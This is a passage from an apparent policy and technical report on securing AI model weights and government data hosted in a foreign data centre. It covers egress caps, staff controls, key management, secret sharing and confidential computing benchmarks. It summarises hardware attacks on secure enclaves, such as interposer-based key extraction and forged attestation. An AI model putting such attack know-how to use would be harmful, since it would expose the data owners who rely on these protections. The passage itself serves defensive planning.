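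Shah and Feldman don't cite a case in which a neighbouring tenant stole anything. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned site in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024, but the concern was a nearby missile base. They also report that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, which suggests most of the largest AI clusters are not in shared buildings. Smaller deployments, such as a ministry's model in a rented room, are probably more exposed than the frontier models they emphasise.

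Part of the danger exists even in a single-tenant building, where a contractor could tamper with a server. A neighbouring tenant mainly gains a legitimate reason to be in the building every day for years, which would suit an intelligence service willing to wait.

Shah and Feldman recommend standards for access, staff screening and hardware, but the US government has retreated from several relevant measures. A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep some model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. That rule and a 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers are now effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres. Even if these measures were in force, US regulators would have little authority over a data centre's landlord in Kuala Lumpur.

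Guest states must therefore rely mainly on contracts. A could ask for a separate room, the names of current tenants and notice of new ones. The landlord may refuse if space is scarce, and the names will not help much if a tenant is a front company for B's intelligence service.

### What a limit on outgoing traffic can do

Suppose A's model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights take up one terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. A network link carrying 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second could send them out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, this would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

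Engineers call this kind of cap egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. At 1 megabit per second, A's hall could send out at most 10.8 GB a day, or about 1% of the model. A thief using the entire link would need three months to copy the whole model and would leave no capacity for the normal service, so someone would probably notice.

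Anthropic limits outgoing traffic, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper also recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that software inside the data hall cannot start a transfer by itself.

A text service can still work under a bandwidth cap. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes, or roughly 20,000 English words, per second. If each answer appears at 20 words per second, the link could carry about 1,000 answers at once, or somewhat fewer after the overhead of encryption and addressing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than model weights, so A could set a tighter cap with less harm to its users. A service that returned images or video would need a much looser cap.

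The cap does far less for smaller secrets.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A million prompts of 1,000 bytes each | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

A limit on the rate of outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model's weights for months could still let an insider copy out a month of citizens' questions in an afternoon. Design ideas can take up even less data, and RAND notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

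The cap also doesn't stop people from carrying data out. A portable drive that holds 1 TB fits in a pocket, and with the cap in place, carrying one out is the fastest way to remove data. Legitimate transfers may have to leave the same way. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware cap around the machines that hold the weights, and require anything too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. If A wanted to copy an updated model to a backup site, someone would have to carry a drive past the guards, who would need a way to distinguish it from a stolen one. The cap also needs physical protection, because anyone who can connect another cable can bypass it.

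### Controls on people

Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present at all times in rooms that hold protected models. Everyone without the highest clearance, including vendors' engineers, would need a continuous escort. Two people would also have to approve important commands involving the weights or their keys.

Requiring two people to work together can greatly reduce the risk of theft. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, and colleagues' loyalties are independent, both members of a random pair would help in only one case in 10,000. But a host state can put pressure on both people at once, so their decisions are no longer independent. A could reduce this risk by pairing one of its own employees with one of the operator's. Rotating the pairs also makes collusion harder. The second person has to understand the work, and a lack of such understanding was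 the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts. In a fire or a cooling failure, waiting for a second person may be dangerous.

Vetting is meant to reduce the number of untrustworthy insiders. The draft standard has five tiers of sensitivity, with interviews for the highest two and new checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is limited and that companies may need a government's help. This is a bigger problem abroad, because B's government has the best information about local technicians. If a technician works for B's intelligence service, B is unlikely to tell A.

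Strict controls on staff also have drawbacks for the employer. Thiergart considers US government clearance too slow for the AI industry, which relies heavily on foreign engineers, and thinks that strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting design ideas from capable states might even require restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. A government might persuade its own officials to accept such rules, but an hourly contractor in another country is more likely to take a different job.

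A could post its own guards in the hall if B agreed. They could record who came in, call A's capital and refuse to open the door. They could not lawfully fight B's police, and B could cancel their visas. Under an agreement like Estonia's with Luxembourg, they would not have personal immunity from arrest either. Their main value would be making it harder for B to enter secretly. But guards on a long posting are insiders too, and B would have time to try to recruit them.

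### Controls on rooms and hardware

Tenants in shared halls often put their racks in a cage, a locked enclosure usually made of steel mesh. A cage keeps out other tenants and stops honest staff from opening the wrong server. It protects much less against the operator, who may hold a spare key and controls the cables and cooling pipes outside. Thiergart and colleagues want a room more like a vault, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless safety rules require them, and controlled entrances with two interlocking doors. A could have such a room built in B, but would then have to trust or watch the builders.

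Cameras and door sensors can send their records to A's capital, where B's police have no authority over the staff who hold them. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining tamper-evident cameras and logged access with cryptographic proof of what the machines are running, so that outsiders can check both. This would make it much harder to alter a recording unnoticed.

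But the camera pictures leave through B's telecom network, so if they stop, A has to decide whether someone is in the hall or a digger has cut a cable. The draft SL5 standard allows 5 or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how staff store the protected material. Someone watching from another continent can meet that deadline only by sending people who are already in B, and those people may work for the operator. A could instead have the machines erase their keys when monitoring fails, but that could shut down the service by accident. Badly placed cameras may also record passwords and sensitive documents.

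Parts inspection is meant to catch hardware that someone altered before it arrived. Thiergart and colleagues require checks for counterfeits and tampering, and have buyers test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work. Sampling can reveal widespread problems but is likely to miss a single targeted change. If someone has altered one chip in a batch of 1,000, testing 50 at random gives a 5% chance of including it. If they have altered 20, the chance of including at least one is about 64%. Inspectors may also miss an alteration in a chip they test.

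The best-known allegation of this kind is unproven. Lee lists a 2018 attack on Supermicro servers as a Chinese supply-chain attack. Bloomberg reported that year that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on Supermicro's circuit boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. Such an attack is plausible even without this case, particularly through spare parts, which keep arriving long after the first inspection.

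Failed disks need their own rule because a disk that no longer works in a server may still hold readable data. Suppliers often want failed parts back under warranty. A should pay to keep the disks, have two people destroy them on site, and check each serial number against an inventory. This control depends on the inventory being complete and the two people being independent of each other. Encrypting the disks from the start limits the damage if one goes missing.

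One-way links use a data diode, a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. A diode pointing out of the hall could send monitoring records to A without letting anyone outside send commands back through it. One pointing inwards could deliver software or prompts without letting the weights leave by the same path. However, a useful AI service has to return answers, so at least one outgoing path remains and still needs a traffic limit. Diodes also make faults harder to deal with, because the receiver can't use the same link to report missing data.

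### RAND's design for secure inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 site instead of adding protections to an ordinary data centre. The site would run trained models, which is called inference, but would not train new ones. Inference requires far fewer functions than general cloud computing, and the design leaves out the features it does not need because each one gives an attacker something else to exploit.

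Data diodes control the flow of information between strictly separated parts of the site. The researchers recommend formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a design behaves as specified, for the most critical components and the rules by which the parts communicate. The aim is to protect the weights, the algorithms and users' data from theft and tampering, even by the most capable states. Because a proof applies only to the design, someone still has to check that the installed hardware matches it.

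RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make sites built this way unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young (2026), describes a data centre based on similar choices, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what can be brought inside. Its users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

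These constraints would affect A's two services differently. Officials could probably wait until the next morning for the model's draft replies, but citizens with a question about benefits would expect an answer within seconds. A change in the tax rules might require a new software release, which would have to go through all the required checks. Because few people would be allowed inside, broken machines might stay broken for weeks, so A would need to buy spares in advance.

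In return, A would have far fewer insiders to worry about. Fixed software leaves administrators with little to change, and spare machines reduce the need for remote hands. B would still control the electricity and could still send people into the site, where the machines would be within their reach. RAND's researchers believe such a site could be built today with proven technology, but they recommend detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so the real running costs are probably still unknown.

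## Encrypting stored data and keeping the keys elsewhere

Even if B can always enter the building, A can encrypt its stored data to try to make whatever B takes useless. Encryption turns files into ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. Nobody can realistically guess a 256-bit key, so an attacker has to obtain it or find someone who can use it. The protection therefore depends on where the keys are and who can use them.

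### Envelope encryption

Cloud services usually protect stored data with two layers of keys, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the files, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts without releasing the keys inside it.

Suppose one of A's ministries saves a case file on the servers in B:

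1. The storage service asks the key service for a new data key.
2. The key service generates a random 256-bit number, and the HSM encrypts a copy of it with the master key.
3. The key service returns two versions of the data key, one readable and one encrypted.
4. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable version and then erases that version.
5. It stores the encrypted version beside the file.

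To open the file later, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to the HSM, which decrypts it. The storage service then uses the decrypted key to decrypt the file. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes much the same sequence in *External key stores*, part of its technical documentation.

Two layers of keys are faster than one because only the 32-byte data key has to pass through the HSM, and sending a terabyte of model weights through it would take a long time. Two layers also limit the damage from a leak. If each file has its own data key, someone who steals a data key can read only the file it encrypts, and A still has only one master key to guard.

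A hardware security module (HSM) makes the master key very hard to extract, but it decrypts data keys for anyone with the right credentials. A dishonest administrator with those credentials can therefore obtain the data keys without stealing the master key.

### Four ways to hold the master key

Most customers let the provider create and keep the master key. Someone who pulls a disk out of a rack then gets only ciphertext, because the master key is in a separate device. An order to the provider to hand over data is more dangerous, because the provider has both the files and the key service. Its software already decrypts the files in normal operation, so it can usually produce readable data. The location of the keys also affects who can give such an order, as when Apple moved its Chinese customers' keys to China.

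A customer can instead generate the master key and give the provider a copy, which the industry calls "bring your own key". According to AWS's *Key stores*, this lets customers choose how to generate the key, keep a backup, and set an expiry date or delete AWS's copy immediately. While the provider holds a copy, it can use the key much as it uses its own, so the customer is hardly safer from a legal order or a dishonest administrator. The benefit comes once the customer deletes that copy, since later orders then yield only ciphertext.

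"Hold your own key" means the master key stays in an external key manager, which A could run in a ministry at home. AWS first encrypts the data key with a key of its own, and A's key manager then encrypts the result again, so neither side can decrypt the data key alone. However, AWS still gives the unencrypted data key to the storage service, which needs it to encrypt and decrypt the files. An administrator who can get into the running service may therefore be able to read what the service reads.

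The effect of an order is less certain under this arrangement, because A's key manager has to answer routine requests automatically, and a request that the provider makes to satisfy a court in C may look like any other. Google Cloud can attach a reason to each request, which lets the customer's key manager refuse some of them. But Google supplies the reason, so A would have to trust a company subject to C's orders to label its requests correctly.

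A can also encrypt data on its own machines before uploading it and never give the provider a key. Someone who takes a disk, a host state that orders the provider to hand over data, and a dishonest administrator would then all get only ciphertext. This works well for backups, but the provider's computers cannot search the files or feed them to a model.

| Arrangement | Seized disk | Order to the operator | Dishonest administrator |
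|---|---|---|---|
| Provider creates and holds the master key | Ciphertext | Usually readable data | Whatever the account can decrypt |
| Customer supplies the key, provider holds it | Ciphertext | Usually readable data, until the customer deletes the provider's copy | The same, until then |
| Customer holds the key in an external manager | Ciphertext | Ciphertext if the manager refuses; readable data if it answers or a data key is still in memory | Whatever the running service has decrypted |
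| Customer encrypts before upload | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

AWS considers all its options equally secure and says external key stores "are not recommended". It promises 99.999% availability for standard and imported keys, which allows about five minutes of failure a year, but makes no such promise for external keys. Microsoft is testing a similar service and also advises customers to use it only when they have to (*External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*).

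The warning about reliability is sound, although both companies would probably rather sell their standard products. The claim about security is less convincing for a guest state. AWS says that nobody, including its employees, can retrieve customers' keys or use them without permission. This restriction may well stop thieves, but AWS also builds and updates the system that enforces it. A government with authority over AWS could try to order the company to make a change, as Britain did with Apple. An external key gives A some protection against such a change.

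### What AI companies offer

Google Cloud's customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) cover its platform for building and running AI models. The customer's key encrypts stored model files, uploaded data and the disks of the machines that train models, but Google's own keys protect details such as job and dataset names. A training job needs a key in the same region, so if A trained a model in B with a key in Google's own key service, the key would also be in B. Google also lets customers use external keys, which can stay outside B.

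Two of Google's services store users' conversations, including their prompts, so that users can continue them later. One keeps them for up to 24 hours and the other for up to seven days. Google Cloud encrypts this data with its own keys unless the customer sets up a special profile that applies the customer's key. Amazon's AI service likewise encrypts models that customers import with keys AWS owns, unless the customer chooses their own key.

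OpenAI lets business customers encrypt their stored data under a master key that OpenAI never holds. It calls this "bring your own key", although it is closer to what AWS calls holding your own key. Because companies use these terms differently, a buyer should ask where the master key is and who can use it.

OpenAI's customers connect a key service from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four companies are American, so a foreign ministry that kept its master key with one of them would leave both the data and the key under American jurisdiction. OpenAI allows the connected service to forward requests to a key stored elsewhere, which would reduce this problem.

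Anthropic also applies the customer's key only to data written after the key takes effect, and can preserve some data outside the key's protection. A fuller version of the same page, from June 2026, listed caches, audit logs and data kept for less than 24 hours among the exceptions.

A's key manager log may not reveal a dishonest administrator, because it records few of the times someone reads data. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI keeps readable data keys in memory and rechecks them with the customer's key service every hour, so customers see far fewer key requests than messages. An encrypted disk attached to an Amazon server can run for months or years without another key request, according to AWS. During that time, an administrator on the server could copy the whole disk without creating an entry in A's log.

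### Splitting a key among several holders

If A keeps its only master key at home, the war or fire that makes a foreign backup necessary may also destroy the key. Keeping copies in several places would solve that problem, but each extra copy could be stolen. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret, such as a key, into shares so that any group of shares of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group reveals nothing about it.

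The method works because three points determine a quadratic curve. A can choose a random curve whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and give each of five holders a different point from elsewhere on the curve. Any three of them can then work out the curve and read off the secret.

Take a tiny example with the secret 5. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. A chooses the curve

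f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

where 3 and 2 are random numbers. The five shares are:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 + 9 + 18 = 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 + 12 + 32 = 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 + 15 + 50 = 70 | 2 |

For any quadratic, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). If the first three holders meet, they calculate 30 − 6 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

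Holders 1 and 2 alone can only reduce the calculation to 24 + f(3). The missing share, f(3), could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems replace 17 with a prime large enough for a 256-bit key.

Suppose each holder is available with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five are available is

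10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If an enemy compromises each holder with probability 0.1, also independently, the chance that it gets three or more shares is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

A single holder would be available with probability 0.9 and compromised with probability 0.1, so splitting the key improves availability and reduces the risk of theft. Requiring all five shares would make theft far less likely, but the key would be available only 59% of the time.

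These figures are too optimistic if the holders are five states in one alliance. Allies share intelligence, often buy security equipment from the same companies, and may all depend on one large power that could ask each of them for its share. A war could also cut off several holders at once. If there were an extra 5% chance of a single event exposing all five shares, the probability of the secret being exposed would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009, or about 0.058, nearly seven times the earlier figure. A could reduce these shared risks by including a neutral state or one of its own distant embassies, though a holder with no tie to A may be less willing to help in a crisis.

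Microsoft's Managed HSM uses split control. Recovering a customer's HSM cluster requires several keys that the customer holds offline, so no single person can do it. With Shamir's scheme, the machine that combines the shares briefly has the whole secret, so A should not combine them on a computer in B's data hall.

### Deleting data by destroying the key

If A destroys every copy of a master key, all the data protected by it become permanently unreadable. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. It also works on copies that A cannot find or reach, such as a disk image in a police laboratory in B. A could make a whole archive unreadable shortly before expected trouble, without sending anyone to B.

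The method fails for any file that someone has already decrypted or whose data key they have copied. Destroying the key also may not stop a running machine. On Amazon's servers, the unencrypted data key stays in special hardware for as long as the encrypted disk is attached, so losing the master key has no immediate effect, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. OpenAI and Anthropic say they lose access to a customer's data within about an hour after the customer disables the key. In an hour, someone could copy 450 GB over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. A would therefore also need to shut down its machines, which B or the operator might be able to prevent.

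Crypto-shredding also makes it easy for a customer to lose its encrypted data by mistake. OpenAI advises customers to test revocation only in a separate trial workspace, because no one can recover the data if the key is permanently lost. Google Cloud gives a similar warning about external keys. An intruder who took over A's key manager could destroy the archive in minutes, or threaten to destroy it unless A paid a ransom.

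### The cost of a distant key

A master key in country A protects stored data in country B, but the service then depends on the connection between the two countries. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less to an external key manager. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the servers could be at most 3,500 kilometres from the key manager, even with a perfectly straight cable. Servers in Southeast Asia would be too far from a ministry in Europe to meet this recommendation.

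If B cuts the link, a running server may keep working for some time with the data keys in its memory, but it will have trouble at the next restart. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, the server's hardware discards the data key when someone detaches an encrypted disk, and the disk cannot be attached again without the master key. B could therefore stop A's model by briefly cutting the power and keeping the link cut. A faulty cable and an ordinary power failure together could have the same effect by accident. Google Cloud's AI platform rejects requests while an external key is unavailable, and access can take another 10 minutes to return after the key is available again.

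A could put a second key manager in B so that the servers could restart without the link, but B's police could then seize it or force someone to use it. A has to decide whether disclosure or loss of the service worries it more. It might accept the risk of an outage for the benefits model, but could leave the keys in B for a weather service with no personal data.

Because the provider adds an extra layer of encryption, A cannot decrypt its data with its own key alone. AWS customers cannot decrypt their data outside AWS even if they hold the external key, because AWS holds the other key. Google's external keys work the same way. If C ordered the provider to stop serving A, A could have all its ciphertext and its master key at home and still be unable to read the data. A therefore needs another copy that it encrypted itself and can decrypt without the provider.

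### What Estonia has published about its controls

Allan Allmere, an adviser at Estonia's justice and digital ministry, told ITPro for its article *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* that each ministry encrypts a full backup before sending it to Luxembourg over a private encrypted connection. Authorised users can download the data at any time, but nobody can alter or delete it, and each ministry must test once a year that it can restore its systems. A 2020 factsheet from e-Estonia, the government's showcase for its digital services, lists 10 datasets for the backup, including the population register, the land registry and court files.

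The ban on alteration and deletion should help against ransomware or an intruder with a stolen ministry password, but it cannot stop someone from physically destroying the disks. The yearly test may be more valuable, because it would reveal a damaged backup or a missing key while the originals still exist.

e-Estonia's *Data embassy* says that Estonia uses KSI (Keyless Signature Infrastructure) Blockchain for data integrity, meaning assurance that no one has changed the data. Systems of this type calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a record, and combine it with many others in a chain that is very hard to rewrite unnoticed. If someone in Luxembourg changed one line of the land registry, its hash would no longer match. The check would not reveal that someone had read the registry. It also cannot restore the original line, so Estonia needs clean copies as well.

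Estonia has published much less about who holds the keys. Its website and factsheet describe the data embassy as fully under Estonian control but do not mention the keys. The OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*, a case study that Estonia supplied in 2017, listed confidentiality abroad among the technical problems that were still being solved. In the ITPro article, Daniel Nieto of the research firm Gartner says the home state keeps the keys, but he is describing data embassies in general.

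Estonia may have good reasons for secrecy, since a published list of key holders would help an attacker. But where the keys are kept matters a great deal for a backup meant to survive an invasion. Allmere says each ministry has to prepare its backup so that other people could rebuild from it. Those people would also need the keys, so at least some way of recovering them would have to survive outside Estonia.

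### What B can learn or store for later

Encryption hides the content of messages, but B's telecom companies can still record traffic metadata, which shows which addresses exchange traffic with the hall, when, and how much. If A's foreign ministry sends the model 10 times its usual number of questions the night before a summit with B, B can detect the surge without reading any of them. When a chatbot sends its answers a few words at a time, the sizes and timing of the messages can also hint at the subject.

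A can hide individual citizens' addresses by having them connect to a gateway in A, which sends everything to B through one encrypted tunnel. A can also hide changes in volume by filling quiet periods with dummy data, which would take little bandwidth for a text service but a lot for video.

B can also copy encrypted traffic and disks now and wait for a way to read them. An official in A might sell the key years later, an investigator might find an old backup of it, or codebreaking methods might improve. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and the other older public-key methods that many systems still use to exchange or protect keys, though no such machine is publicly known. Forward secrecy protected Windscribe's old traffic when Ukraine seized its servers, but it would not help if B could break the key exchange itself.

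Some stored files are more exposed to this risk than others. AWS requires external master keys to use 256-bit AES, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key with the file, and says customers who connect it to Microsoft's key service must choose RSA. Someone who copied both the file and its encrypted key could decrypt the file if a quantum computer later broke RSA. Destroying the master key would not prevent this, because the computer could recover it from the public key, which is not secret.

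The danger is greatest for data that must stay secret for decades, such as a child's medical file. For such records, A should already use post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, on its network links and for its keys.

### Data that a server is using

With ordinary encryption, a server must decrypt data before computing on them. When A's model answers a question about benefits, the weights, the citizen's prompt, any case files it looks up and the answer are readable in the machine's memory or chips. Google Cloud says that the customer's key covers the stored files of a running model but not data in memory. Splitting the master key or keeping it in A does not protect the data in memory.

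A's key manager can require attestation before it releases a key, so that a server running altered software doesn't receive one. But once the server has the key, anyone who can read its memory can take the data key or the decrypted data. The archive is easier to protect because it can stay encrypted in B for years without anyone using the key there. A can also limit what the live service exposes by sending it only the case file needed for each question, instead of the whole register. A cannot limit the exposure of the weights in this way, because they have to stay decrypted while the model is running.

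## Protecting data and models while they are being processed

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a server is processing them, when ordinary encryption leaves them readable. The processor reserves an area of memory for one customer, encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks access by all other software, including the operator's. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE).

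Intel's main version for cloud servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software. Cloud companies run many VMs on one server under a controlling program called the hypervisor. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. An older Intel product, SGX, protects selected parts of a program, but Intel plans to phase it out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

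### From a citizen's question to an encrypted answer

Suppose A's benefits model runs on a server of this kind in B, and a citizen asks whether she can claim housing support after a divorce.

1. The manufacturer has built a secret into the processor. The processor derives a signing key from it, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The operator starts A's virtual machine. The processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement, which would change if anyone altered a single byte.
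3. A verifier, which is a computer in A, sends the machine a random number. The processor returns a signed report with that number, the measurement, the version of its security firmware and a public key that the VM has just generated. The GPU sends a report of its own.
4. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurement with the one A calculated from the software it approved.
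5. If everything matches, A's key manager sends the key to the model weights, encrypted so that only this VM can read it.
6. The VM decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
7. The citizen's question arrives encrypted with a key that only the VM holds. The model works out the answer, and the VM encrypts it before it leaves.

Steps 3 and 4 are the attestation. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The server holds nothing secret until step 5, so a machine that fails the check gets only encrypted weights. The verifier has to be outside B, because B could order a local verifier to approve anything.

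Attestation could also expose the kind of secret software change that Britain's notice to Apple might require. If the operator installed an update that copied prompts, the measurement would no longer match, and A's key manager would not release the key at the next start. But this works only if A examines each version before approving it, because the verifier will accept any approved version, even one that copies prompts. The measurement also covers only the software at launch, so it does not show whether someone later exploited a flaw in it.

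### Which parts the hardware protects

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that a confidential GPU needs a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP to manage the protected VM. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 encrypts the commands and data that pass between the CPU and the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so protected traffic between H100s has to go through the CPU.

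Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between GPUs, but researchers disagree about whether it also encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted in memory, and *Confidential LLM Inference* expected Blackwell to add this. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both Blackwell and the previous generation keep the weights readable in GPU memory and only control which software may read them, because encrypting every access would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid tested only speed, not security, so their paper does not settle the question.

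The difference is small for a software attacker and larger for someone with a laboratory, although GPU memory is sealed in the same package as the GPU and is much harder to tap than main memory, which comes in modules that a technician can unplug. A should ask Nvidia for a written answer about the exact model it is renting, because Nvidia's design is proprietary and outsiders have trouble checking it themselves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says the proprietary design makes it difficult to judge whether the system would withstand various attacks.

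| Where the data are | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory, with TDX or SEV-SNP | Encryption | The processor cannot tell whether it is reading the latest version |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encryption | Timing and volume |
| GPU memory, H100 | Access control | Readable data in the memory chips |
| GPU memory, Blackwell | Access control; accounts of encryption conflict | Possibly the same |
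| Links between GPUs, H100 | None on the direct link | Anything sent over it |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Encryption | Timing and volume |
| Electricity and the outside network | None | The whole service can stop |

Nvidia is no longer the only choice for confidential AI. AMD announced that its processors would manage Google's TPU 8tx, the first of Google's own AI chips in the cloud to offer confidential computing. AMD says the data is encrypted in the processor's memory and on the way to the TPU, "with hardware isolation during accelerator execution". This wording suggests that the TPU controls access to the data, but not necessarily that it encrypts the data in its memory.

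### What the protection costs in speed

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, since the GPU calculates about as fast as before. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each round of tokens, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Asad and Grunseid found that with protection on, each command took about 12 microseconds longer on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU.

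One test ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200 with a batch of 8 requests. Each round needed about 185 commands, and the protection delayed each command by 12 microseconds, adding about 2.2 milliseconds per round. The measured time per round rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. A larger batch spreads the same delay over more requests. Software that bundles more of the commands removes most of the delay, but with no bundling the protection cut output by 48%.

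Using several GPUs slows the model further, because they constantly exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. Much of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so short answers are slowed proportionally more than long ones.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on the older H100 in Google's cloud. With protection on, the first token also took 22% longer to arrive from the smaller of the two models tested and 28% longer from the larger.

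| Model | Hardware | Load | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 × B200 | 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| The same | 8 × B200 | 32 at once, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, improved software | 1 × B200 | 1 to 32 at once | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 × B200 | 64 at once | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 × H100 | 10 new requests per second | 15% |
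| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 × H100 | 5 new requests per second | 17.5% |

The last two figures use the same raw numbers as Wang and colleagues but are lower than the 17.7% and 21.1% they report, because they divide the loss by the protected system's output and the figures here divide it by the unprotected system's. Batch sizes also differ between the two papers, so the rows do not show exactly how much Blackwell improved on Hopper. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, also found that the penalty shrank as batches and prompts grew.

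Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low overhead figures. Their method was sound, since they ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and off, and they published the bad results as well as the good ones. They also found that training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer per step with the protection on, at their recommended settings.

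A benefits chatbot mostly gives short answers, so A should plan for a loss nearer 14% than 3%. A service that would need 100 GPUs without protection would need about 116 with it (100 ÷ 0.86). The extra GPUs are a real expense, but few governments would reject the protection for that reason alone.

### Three attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. All three required brief physical access to the server and control of its system software. The equipment for each attack cost between about $50 and $1,000, although commentators had long treated such attacks as work for expensive laboratories.

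Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack, which uses a device that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. The device redirects memory traffic, and the researchers used it to break the protection of both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek. It worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targeted DDR4, but it only observed memory traffic. The encryption in these processors turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time, so an eavesdropper can match repeated patterns to known values. Intel acknowledged that both WireTap and Battering RAM could expose SGX's attestation keys.

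TEE.fail, from the same group as WireTap, extended that method in October to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack took three minutes, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

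TEE.fail exposed a machine's memory and also its attestation key, which an attacker can use to sign false reports that a machine is protected. SecurityWeek explained that the researchers used this to run AI work without any protection while appearing to pass Nvidia's checks. Nvidia's GPU protection depends on the main processor's, so it failed too, although nobody had broken into the GPU.

The manufacturers accepted the findings but declined to treat them as product faults. Their threat models, the lists of attackers their products are designed to resist, do not include attackers who use interposers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plan for a fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement to the same effect. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks,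 according to Wombatech (2025), a website that reposted the Ars Technica report.

The companies had stated this limit in their technical papers for years. But many buyers probably missed it, because the usual sales claim is that confidential computing protects data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers.

### What researchers found in 2026

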